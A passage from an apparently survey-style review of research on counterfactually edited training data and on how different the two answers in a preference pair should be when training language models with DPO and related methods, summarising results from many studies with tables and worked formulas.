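Most of these methods don't use the pairing between each edit and its original, unlike Teney and colleagues' gradient loss for images. *Analogical Structure, Minimal Contextual Cues and Contrastive Distractors* (Jiang and Merlo, 2026) studied how the arrangement of examples affects learning, using English verbs that can appear in more than one sentence pattern, as in "she loaded hay onto the truck" and "she loaded the truck with hay."

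Small models learned the rules from a few hundred to a thousand sentence-completion exercises, and scored higher on these exercises than large language models given few or no examples. Analogy, which means arranging sentences so that one relation parallels another, contributed most to this efficiency. Including wrong answers that contrasted with the right one and keeping the context to a minimum also helped. Jiang and Merlo caution that they compared two ways of learning, training and prompting, and that their results are not a judgment of large language models in general.

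## Why do counterfactual edits often fail to improve generalization?

Kaushik and colleagues' gains on Amazon, Yelp and Twitter were all for judging sentiment. Natural language inference, the task with pairs of sentences, has given less encouraging results. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on three sets of sentence pairs:

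- 8,300 pairs collected by Kaushik's team, made up of 1,700 originals and their edits
- 8,300 ordinary pairs from SNLI, the dataset that supplied the originals
- the 1,700 originals alone

They tested all three on out-of-distribution data from MNLI, a collection that poses the same task with text from ten other sources. The edited set did better than the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than the same number of ordinary pairs. This was probably not due to chance, since the researchers drew five different samples of ordinary pairs and trained 20 times on each set.

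Another test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair. The phrase doesn't change whether the sentence is true, but it may mislead a classifier that treats negation as a sign of contradiction. The classifier trained on edits did worse on this test than the one trained on ordinary pairs. It even did worse than the one trained on only the 1,700 originals.

Huang and colleagues also counted distinct four-word sequences and found 60,200 in the ordinary set, 42,500 in the edited set and 21,500 in the originals. An edit repeats most of the sentence it starts from, so it adds less new wording than a new example does. The researchers suspect that the edits helped mainly by adding variety, which ordinary examples add faster.

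### What an edit costs

If an edited example is worth no more than a new one, editing is worthwhile only when it costs less. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) studied this in *More Bang for Your Buck*, using yes-or-no questions about short passages. Workers added or removed up to four words in a question to flip its answer, which expanded the set from 4,000 questions to 17,000.

Let $r$ be the price of an edit divided by the price of a new question. A group of one new question and three edits then costs as much as $1 + 3r$ new questions. If $r = 1/3$, a group costs as much as two new questions, so a budget that would buy 1,500 new questions buys 750 groups, or 3,000 questions in total. Khashabi and colleagues estimate that the groups would then be about 10 per cent more effective on questions edited by experts and 5 per cent more effective on questions from another collection. The groups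 remained the better purchase until $r$ reached about 0.6. When an edit cost as much as a new question, so that the budget bought the same number of questions either way, the groups had no advantage on two of the three test sets.

The argument therefore depends on the price. The team paid $0.20 per edited question but guessed that a new one would typically cost $0.60. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, measured working time instead. Professional annotators read a text and wrote three sentences about it, one for each inference label. In two of the five versions of the task, they started from existing sentences and edited them. The annotators took three to four minutes per text in every version, so editing saved no noticeable time. Huang and colleagues conclude from this that paying crowd workers for edits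 has no obvious value for collecting training data.

Neither study is conclusive. One compares a real price with an estimated one. In the other, annotators turned an unlabelled sentence into three new ones and could delete it and start again, which is a different job from editing a finished example to flip its label. The ratio probably also varies between tasks. An inference sentence of about a dozen words takes little time to type, so editing one can't save much time.

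### Changing the verb but not the number

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why edits can do harm as well as add little. In its example, the first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second sentence correctly says that the two children near the lady are eating something, and an editor makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking".

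Changing "two" to "three" would have changed the label just as well. The verb and the number are both robust features, meaning their relation to the label stays the same when the data change. But the editor leaves "two" in place, so a classifier learns to ignore it, as with "slow" in the "dull and slow" film review. If editors always change the verb, the classifier may wrongly accept a sentence about three children. Ordinary data would probably have included some sentences made false by a wrong number.

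Joshi and He work this out in a linear model, which is easiest to follow with three features. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, equally often. The verb feature $x_1$ and the number feature $x_2$ are robust, and $x_s$ is spurious:

$$x_1 = m_1 y + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = m_2 y + \text{noise}, \qquad x_s = y + \text{noise}$$

The noise has variance 1 in each case, and $m_1^2 + m_2^2 = 1$, so $m_1^2$ is the verb's share of the robust signal. A linear regression predicts $y$ from the three features.

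1. Without edits, nothing in the data distinguishes the spurious feature from the robust ones. The weights are $m_1/3$, $m_2/3$ and $1/3$.
2. A complete edit flips the label and moves both robust features to the other side, but leaves $x_s$ alone. Every value of $x_s$ now occurs equally often with both labels, so its weight is zero. The weights are $m_1/2$, $m_2/2$ and 0, which is the right classifier.
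3. A partial edit flips the label and moves only $x_1$. Now $x_2$ also occurs equally often with both labels, and the regression treats it exactly as it treats $x_s$. The weights are $m_1/(1 + m_1^2)$, 0 and 0.

Partial editing removes the spurious feature at the cost of a robust one. To decide when that is a bad trade, Joshi and He use test data in which the spurious feature is pure noise, and measure the average squared difference between a classifier's scores and those of the right classifier. They state that partial editing is worse than no editing if

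$$m_1^2 < \frac{1 + \sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767$$

With more features, $m_1^2$ becomes the squared norm of the edited part. The published proof mistakenly omits the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features that arises because both depend on the label. When this correlation is included, the error is $1/6$ without edits and $(1 - m_1^2)/(2 + 2m_1^2)$ with partial edits, and the threshold falls to $1/2$. The table shows that the threshold is also $1/2$ when error is measured by counting wrong labels instead of squared differences.

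| Training data | Verb's share of the robust signal | Correct labels on test data |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | any | 76.0% |
| Verb edited | 0.25 | 69.1% |
| Verb edited | 0.5 | 76.0% |
| Verb edited | 0.75 | 80.7% |
| Both robust features edited | any | 84.1% |

The argument still holds after the correction, but partial editing does harm in fewer cases than the paper states. The same edits could also help on one test set and hurt on another, because the threshold depends on how the spurious feature relates to the label in the new data. If that relation reversed, the classifier trained without edits would fall to 50 per cent, and any partial edit would be an improvement. If it stayed the same, that classifier would reach 92.1 per cent and beat even complete editing.

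### Training on one kind of edit

To look for this effect in real data, Joshi and He sorted the inference edits by kind. They built training sets of 700 originals and 700 edits of a single kind, and compared each one with a set of 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table's columns are the kinds of edit in the test set, and its figures are percentages of correct labels.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
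|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on replaced words or on insertions gave the best results on the same kind of edit but mostly poor results on the others. The largest drop was on negation, where training on insertions gave 55.0 per cent, compared with 69.3 for training on ordinary pairs. That test set had only 80 examples, so the gap is about 11 examples, but training on insertions also lost 7 points on the 406 examples with a replaced word. Training on replaced phrases generalized best to other kinds of edit, perhaps because that category is broad enough to include many of them.

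The damage depends on how much of the training data consists of edits. When only a tenth of Joshi and He's 7,000 training pairs were edits, training with insertions did exactly as well on negation as training on ordinary pairs. Edits to yes-or-no questions, which made up about 7 per cent of a larger training set, also generalized better. Among these, edits that replaced words raised accuracy on questions in which a number had been changed from 61.0 to 70.8 per cent.

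If missing kinds of edit cause the problem, adding more kinds should help. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples, and accuracy on MNLI rose as they added kinds of edit one at a time. With all the kinds included, the edited set did better than ordinary pairs, but only up to about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary data did better, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result at 8,300. Joshi and He suggest that new ordinary examples keep adding new robust features, while crowd workers keep making the same few kinds of edit.

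Edits also helped less when the starting network was stronger. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2 per cent with edits and 59.7 with ordinary pairs, while RoBERTa scored 70.0 with edits and 73.8 with ordinary pairs. RoBERTa had learned from a larger amount of general text, and may already have been able to use features that are rare in ordinary examples.

### Edits that strengthen shortcuts

Inserting "not" is an easy way to make a sentence false. Ordinary SNLI data already link negation words with contradiction, and Joshi and He found that the edits made the link stronger. They tested classifiers on MNLI pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation word but does not contradict the first. Accuracy was 63.3 per cent after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7 per cent after training on edits. On the test that uses the phrase "and false is not true", accuracy was 57.5 per cent after training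 on ordinary pairs and 49.6 per cent after training on edits.

The edits also strengthened a shortcut based on shared words. When more than 90 per cent of the words in the second sentence also appear in the first, the label is usually "true", and it was "true" even more often in the edited pairs. It is unclear how this affected the classifiers, because those trained on either set got less than 10 per cent right on a test designed to expose the shortcut.

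Other ways of editing avoid the negation problem. In Bowman and colleagues' study, the link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared when annotators produced all three sentences by editing copies of the same text. With Román Jaimes's edits, which change only the first sentence, "nobody is" goes with contradiction in only half of the new test pairs. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) repeat an automatic editing procedure several times because a single round can leave unwanted signals in the data. They report that these signals weaken with repetition.

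Removing a shortcut does not guarantee better generalization. When Bowman and colleagues used their five datasets to prepare networks for eight other language tasks, the sentences written from scratch gave the best results, even though negation was more strongly linked to contradiction in them. Román Jaimes found that training further on the contrasting pairs alone lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs from 89.4 to 84.1 per cent, so the final method mixed in original data.

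### Freer edits

One response is to give up on minimal edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) rewrite most of a film review sentence while keeping its subject matter. A program picks out the concepts in the sentence, such as "movie" and "plot devices". A language model trained only on text of the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence that must contain them. In one version, the new sentence begins with the original's first word. In the other, it keeps the longest opening that expresses no opinion.

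Howard and colleagues compared training sets of 8,173 sentences each. In all but the first, 2,203 of the sentences were edits. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, averaged over 30 training runs.

| Source of edits | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon | Expert contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 | 86.9 |
| Automatic swaps of opposites | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| Free rewriting from the first word | 78.9 | 94.9 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
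| Free rewriting after a neutral opening | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 90.0 |
| Minimal edits by people | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 | 92.8 |

Free rewriting beat ordinary data on every test here, but by only 0.1 to 1.5 points on text from other sources. Minimal edits by people did as well as free rewriting on Amazon and better on Twitter, so the negative finding for inference does not directly apply to sentiment. A classifier can often recognise an opinion from a few words of praise or complaint, which may be why incomplete edits do less harm in sentiment tasks.

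Rewriting without the required concepts gave worse results on nearly every test. Among the concept-based rewrites, those closer to the original usually worked slightly better, but adding more concept-based rewrites stopped helping on Amazon reviews. The labels were also unreliable. When the researchers checked 50 rewrites that kept the neutral opening, only about half had changed the sentiment, so some of the benefit may have come from more varied text rather than contrast.

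### Keeping the context in play

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, keep the minimal edits and change the training. The standard loss can separate an original from its edit most easily by putting weight on the changed words. Qiu and colleagues add a contrastive loss, which compares each text with several others at once. For a text $i$ and another text $p$ with the same label, it is

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ip}/\tau} + \sum_n e^{s_{in}/\tau}}$$

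Here $s$ is the similarity of two texts in the network's internal representation, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum covers the texts in the same training batch that have a different label from $i$, including the edited version of $i$. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and a review has a similarity of 0.8 to another favourable review, 0.6 to its own edited version and 0.2 to an unrelated unfavourable review. The loss is 0.68. The edited version makes up 34 per cent of the denominator and the unrelated review 15 per cent, and training pushes them away in proportion to these shares. Because the unrelated review differs from the original in everything, not just the words the editor changed, the network also has to use the words that the editor left alone.

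The table gives the average accuracy on five out-of-distribution inference tests for models trained on equal amounts of data. The contrastive version of the ordinary data also includes paraphrases made by a translation program.

| Network | Ordinary data | Ordinary data, contrastive loss | Edits | Edits, contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 55.6 |
| RoBERTa | 64.7 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 66.8 |
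| SBERT | 50.9 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| T5 | 55.2 | 56.6 | 63.7 | 65.0 |

With the standard loss, training on counterfactual edits lowered RoBERTa's average and barely changed BERT's or SBERT's. The contrastive loss improved the results from edits for all four networks. On the negation test, three of the four networks did worse when trained on edits with the standard loss than when trained on ordinary data, much as Huang and colleagues had found. PairCFR raised all four scores, but BERT and SBERT still did worse than with ordinary data.

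Some of the improvement comes from the contrastive loss rather than the edits. On sentiment, this loss raised RoBERTa's average from 87.1 to 89.3 per cent with ordinary data and from 87.6 to 89.9 with edits, so the edits added only about half a point with either loss. On the two halves of MNLI, RoBERTa scored 71.8 and 72.1 per cent with PairCFR, only slightly more than the 70.4 and 71.3 it scored with ordinary data and the standard loss.

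Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of edits per original from one to four, and T5's average rose from 58.6 to 64.5 per cent. They attribute the gain to the greater variety, but the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples. Better evidence for the edits is that T5 averaged only 61.2 per cent when trained on 20,000 ordinary pairs, also with the contrastive loss.

### Newer models

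Studies from 2025 and 2026 use language models mainly to write the edits, and often train a much smaller network on them. None of the studies discussed here repeats Huang and colleagues' comparison on a current large model. Doing so would require equal numbers of edited and ordinary inference examples, and a test on text from other sources.

The nearest is *COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026), which trains small models to reproduce a larger model's answers to questions about a passage. A language model replaces the answer in the passage with another of the same type, such as one person's name with another's, and the small model learns from both versions. With 32 pairs from the quiz collection TriviaQA, T5 models gave exactly the right answer 8.8 percentage points more often than with unedited examples on the same budget. The method also did better on three collections from other sources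 and with models from the newer Qwen2.5 family. But a few dozen pairs is well within the range where Joshi and He also found edits useful, so the result doesn't show what would happen with thousands.

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to decide whether an answer meets a criterion such as being free of invented facts. Adding pairs of answers with opposite labels raised the average F1 score over six criteria from 87.9 to 90.4. The pairs supplemented the ordinary examples, and the test answers came from the same collections as the training answers, so this experiment doesn't address the negative findings either.

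Work in several languages suggests that automatic edits can also fail to help. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed effects on accuracy and robustness from adding them to the training data of multilingual BERT. In the inference task, the edits that language models wrote directly in each language changed the classifier's answer only 34 to 51 per cent of the time. In *Macro* (2026), edits from a language model that had not been trained to write them lowered accuracy on two topic-classification datasets by 0.8 and 2.2 per cent, while edits from a model that had been trained to do so raised it slightly.

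## How different should two answers be when a language model learns from the pair?

A chatbot writes whole answers instead of choosing from a few labels as a text classifier does, and two good answers to the same request may not share a single sentence. Developers therefore train language models partly on preference pairs, each made of two answers to one request with the better one marked. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes how one such model was trained, explains that open-ended writing rarely has a single best version, so it helps to learn what makes one answer better than another instead of imitating one text. Whoever builds the pairs can choose how much the two answers differ, and researchers have given conflicting advice about this.

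### From a pair to a training step

Supervised training on good answers is a form of learning from demonstrations. It raises the probability of every word in the sample answer, whether or not that word made the answer good. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also uses the rejected answer:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

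Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model being trained writes an answer with probability $\pi$, and a frozen copy made before this training writes it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, with $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as an answer's score.

The score comes from an older, two-stage method. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to the pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to find a language model that earns a high reward $r$ without moving far from the frozen copy. The best solution to the second stage is

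$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z(x)$. The last term is expensive to estimate, but it is the same for both answers and cancels in the subtraction, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training raises the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability by 2 and lowers the rejected answer's by 3. The scores are then 0.5 apart, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47. Lowering the two logarithms by 1 and 6 gives the same loss, so DPO can make the preferred answer less likely as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

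As with other comparisons, training responds to any difference between the two answers, relevant or not. Only a shared opening cancels exactly, because words shared later follow different text and so can have different probabilities.

### Revising the learner's own answer

Two answers written independently usually differ in length, tone and format as well as in quality. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, therefore proposed a way of making pairs that differ as little as possible, which they call CLAIR:

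1. The model in training answers a request.
2. A stronger model improves the answer's clarity, correctness and engagement with minimal changes.
3. The revision becomes the preferred answer, and the original becomes the rejected one.

In one example, the learner counted two Paris restaurants in a table that listed three. The revision corrected the number but also added a phrase about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", so training on the pair rewards some embellishment along with the correct count.

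The learner was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4-turbo revised its answers. The researchers built three other sets of pairs from the same 32,000 requests. In the table, overlap is the share of distinct words or word pieces in either answer that appear in both. The last two columns show the change in score, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers, at the best of 18 checkpoints during DPO training.

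| Preferred and rejected answers | Overlap | Characters to edit | June 2024 test | August 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over the learner's answer (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +5.05 |
| Better over worse of two learner's answers | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +5.20 |
| Better over worse of two other models' answers | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +4.30 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer over the learner's | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −3.10 |

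The revised pairs are the most alike, though an edit of 1,108 characters is not minimal. With DPO, they did no better than pairs of the learner's own answers. With a different loss, which explicitly raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, training on the revised pairs raised scores by 7.65 and 5.95 points, against 4.65 and 5.35 for pairs of the learner's answers. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent, pairs of the learner's answers did better, with a best gain of 7.63 points against 5.08 for the revised pairs.

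The last row is better evidence for keeping differences small. GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers here too, but from scratch. Supervised training on those answers improved the learner by 2.45 and 5.05 points, while DPO on the pairs made it worse. The answers were therefore useful, and contrasting them with the learner's caused the decline.

Later experiments suggest that a model can learn differences in style from such a contrast. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, trained models on pairs that always ranked Gemma-2-9B's answer above Mistral-7B's. Gemma's answers contained more emojis, and the trained models picked up that style. The AlpacaEval win rate of one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, fell from 14.2 to 10.3 per cent. When a reward model chose the better answer in each of the same pairs, so that either model's answer could be preferred, the win rate rose from 14.2 to 20.0 per cent.

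*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when pairing a learner's answers with those of other models. The average score on three benchmarks was 29.4 when either source could supply the preferred answer. It fell to 23.4 when the learner supplied all the preferred answers, and to 15.9 when it supplied all the rejected ones. If the source always predicts the label, the model can learn to recognise the source instead of the quality of the answer. Some developers also filter out unwanted differences. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

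### When the gap in quality is too small

Other studies found that pairs can be too close. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated 200 answers to each request and scored them with a reward model. They selected the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, the answer nearest the mean, and the answers nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven positions.

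Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 34.6 per cent when it was trained to prefer answers two standard deviations above the mean to answers one deviation above it. When the rejected answers were instead two deviations below the mean, the win rate was 48.2 per cent, about three points higher than with the usual method of pairing the highest answer with the lowest. The highest–lowest pairs produced the lowest training loss, which suggests they were too easy to tell apart.

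Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all the answers as the preferred one and the worst of five random answers as the rejected one. The worst of five is meant to approximate an answer two standard deviations below the mean. On a normal curve, it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below, so avoiding extremely bad answers may matter more than choosing one at an exact distance from the mean.

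He and colleagues had a language model score answers from 0 to 9. On average, pairs two or three points apart gave results 1.3 points better than pairs one point apart and 5.4 points better than pairs at least four points apart. Xiao and colleagues, in contrast, found that small gaps worked worst. This may be because they compared answers from a single model, while He and colleagues drew on many models. With many models, a gap of four points may often mean that one answer had failed completely.

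Small margins also make wrong labels more likely. People who label pairs often disagree, and a model that scores two answers 7 and 8 may easily rank them in the wrong order. If a reviser makes one answer by correcting a specific mistake in the other, the order is more reliable, even if the improvement is slight.

### Far apart in quality, close in everything else

The two sides use "difference" in different senses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues want few differences in the text, while Xiao and colleagues want a clear difference in quality. A pair can have both, as when one corrected number turns a wrong answer into a right one. Huang and Goyal combine the two in a measure called the distance-calibrated reward margin:

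$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

The margin $r_\Delta$ is the difference between the scores a reward model gives the two answers. The distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of word pieces that must change to turn one answer into the other, and the distance $p_\Delta$ is the difference between the log probabilities the learner assigns to them before training. With a margin of 1, a pair with $e_\Delta = 50$ and $p_\Delta = 9$ scores 0.0039, and a pair with $e_\Delta = 500$ and $p_\Delta = 99$ scores a tenth of that.

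Across training sets, this measure correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone, −0.51 for the edit distance and −0.55 for the difference in probability. When Huang and Goyal selected the pair with the highest value for each request, Llama-3.2-1B's win rate rose from 22.8 to 24.8 per cent when trained on its own answers. It rose from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent with answers from Gemma and Mistral, though they also had more answers to choose from in that case. The older LLaMA-2-7B hardly improved when trained on its own answers, perhaps because those answers were already alike.

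Choosing the two most similar answers, without considering the reward margin, reduced LLaMA-2-7B's win rate from 22.4 to 14.8 per cent, not far above the 12.6 per cent it had before training. Similar answers are therefore useful only if they still differ in quality. Leaving out the edit distance instead raised the win rate on AlpacaEval but lowered it on another benchmark, so the best way to measure similarity is still unclear.

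Even good training sets contain many irrelevant differences between the two answers in a pair. Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini for the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs. In the best of their original sets, only 43 per cent of these differences involved a relevant quality and favoured the preferred answer.

### Learning from two weak answers

If a model learns from the difference between two answers, neither answer has to be good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a public collection of answer pairs and removed every answer written by a model about as good as the ones they were training, or better. Supervised training on the remaining preferred answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same answers, paired with even weaker ones, raised it to 64.5.

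In a simpler experiment, Llama-3.2-3B initially used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Supervised training on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but DPO training that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. The pairs taught the model to use more headings but not how many to use. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and putting three headings in both answers left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

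Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the expensive training set used for the open model Tülu 3, in which large models had written the answers and GPT-4o had judged them. They instead had one small model write all the preferred answers and a smaller one write all the rejected ones. They trained the same learner, an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks.

| Pairs | Average of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Learner's average after training |
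|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | various, mostly larger models | 63.0 |

The third row matches the expensive data, but its teacher, Qwen 2.5 3B, outscored the learner on a mathematics test, 63.1 to 31.2. The first row is a stricter test because its teacher's average was more than 11 points below the learner's, but the learner still gained 2.1 points.

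The researchers trained the learner on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap between the two answers' scores reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred answers mattered mainly when it was well below the learner's own. Training did harm in the two pairings where the largest model's answers were preferred to those of the next two sizes down. It lowered the probability of both answers in those pairs, and because both were much better than the learner's, this may have suppressed good behaviour.

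He and colleagues started from the same learner and found that the quality of the preferred answer mattered. Training on pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 out of 9 gave results 9.4 points higher, on average, than training on pairs where it scored 6 or less. The results may be compatible, because the "weak" answers from Qwen 2.5 3B still averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 4.44 for the original preferred answers. Small models can write decent answers to most requests, and the hypothesis may not extend to pairs of very poor answers.

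Geng and colleagues also prove that two weak teachers can improve a stronger learner, in the much simpler case of a linear classifier. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely a classifier matches the correct one, from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect match. The learner has $\alpha_0$, the better teacher $\alpha_c$ and the worse teacher $\alpha_r$. Training moves the learner towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, which contributes a useful signal of

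$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

This signal has to outweigh any errors in the teachers' difference that reinforce the learner's own. With many features, unrelated errors point in nearly independent directions, so they rarely reinforce each other.

Suppose the learner has $\alpha_0 = 0.6$ and classifies 70.5 per cent of cases correctly, while the two teachers have values of 0.3 and 0.1 and classify 59.7 and 53.2 per cent correctly. If all their errors are independent, the best step along the teachers' difference raises the learner's accuracy to 70.8 per cent. A step three times as long lowers it to 69.9 per cent, because the teachers' errors accumulate. The proof therefore supports a limited amount of such training. It also uses a simpler loss than DPO.

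### Are near misses the best mistakes?

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the preference for close pairs with results from programming and mathematics. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions. They then used DPO with correct solutions as the preferred answers and incorrect ones as the rejected answers, varying only the source of the rejected answers. Learners with 7 to 72 billion parameters benefited more from smaller models' mistakes than from their own. In programming, this held for all 18 combinations of learner and smaller model. Replacing a 14-billion-parameter model's own mistakes with those of a 1-billion-parameter model raised its success rate from 59.7 to 63.3 per cent.

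They explain this by what the two answers share. If a task asks for the largest number in a list, a program that returns the smallest gets the central idea wrong. A program that is correct except that it returns zero when all the numbers are negative differs only in a detail, so contrasting it with the right program teaches only a small correction. Among mistakes from the same source, those the learner was less likely to make were also more useful.

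Part of the benefit did not depend on the pairing. When Cai and colleagues moved the wrong programs to unrelated tasks and then scrambled their code, the result was still better than with gibberish of the same length. These findings seem to conflict with Huang and Goyal's measure, which penalises differences in probability. The difference in tasks may explain this, because tests of a program ignore its style, while judges of a conversation may be swayed by it.

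### Isolating one quality

A reward model can learn the same irrelevant cues as a language model. If preferred answers are usually longer, it may reward length, and a language model trained on its scores will write longer answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) counters this with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a request, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of those qualities. The original and the rewrite form a near-minimal pair.

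The rewrite may also change the answer's length or tone, so Crome adds a second kind of pair. It puts the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them equal, since neither answers that question. The Bradley–Terry loss includes both kinds of pair and treats the second kind as ties. The reward model has to score the accurate answer higher under the original question and score both answers equally under the unrelated one, which it cannot do by relying on length. The tie label is an approximation, because one irrelevant answer may still be ruder or more dangerous than the other.

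Crome raised the score of a reward model that compares two answers directly from 81.2 to 87.8 per cent on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better answer. An earlier method of adding comparisons reached 82.5 per cent, and Crome's largest gains over it were in safety and reasoning. With a model that scores each answer separately, Crome did worse than the earlier method on difficult conversations, at 65.8 against 69.2 per cent. Every version of Crome with some kind of tied pair beat the version with only the rewrites.

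Developers can also apply the principle to an agent, a model that carries out a task in steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes pairs made from two attempts that reached the same web page and then diverged, as when one set a task's priority to "low" although the goal required "high". Each pair contains only the actions at that point, so training doesn't penalise the correct steps in the failed attempt.

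Another option is to name the relevant qualities. In *RubricOpt*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the pairs and labels fixed but placed written criteria before both answers during part of the training. The criteria changed the direction of the training steps, but when tested without them, the models did better than those trained with ordinary DPO in some settings and worse in others.

### Changing the request instead of the answers

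Sometimes each answer is better in a different way. Suppose a request contains six instructions, A to F, and one answer follows A, B, C and D while the other follows D, E and F. The first follows more instructions, but preferring it also teaches the model to ignore E and F. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) solves this by replacing E and F in the request with their opposites. For example, "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". The first answer now follows all six instructions and the second follows only D, so the gap grows from one instruction to five without any change to the answers.

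The method also uses pairs that a total score would discard, such as two answers that each follow three instructions, but not the same three. When the researchers sampled five answers to a request in the ordinary way, they could form a pair whose preferred answer was no worse on any instruction only 63 per cent of the time, whereas after reversal they always could.

With this method, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 67.1 on a test of following instructions through a conversation, compared with 62.5 with ordinary DPO. On a second test, the averages were 69.2 and 66.7. The advantage on the first test remained when both methods used the same number of pairs. When trained on sets of 5,000 pairs, models followed 80.9 per cent of instructions with a gap of one instruction, 82.9 per cent with a gap of two and 83.2 per cent with three or more, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the narrowest gap. The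 researchers attribute this partly to errors by the language model that checks the answers, because one mistaken check can reverse a gap of one but not a gap of three. The method also requires each instruction to have a usable opposite, and some have none.

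## Do comparisons need less human effort than demonstrations?

Picking the better of two answers or two robot paths is usually easier than producing a good one, which is the main practical argument for comparisons. But each pick gives the learner very little information. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a choice between two options provides at most one bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

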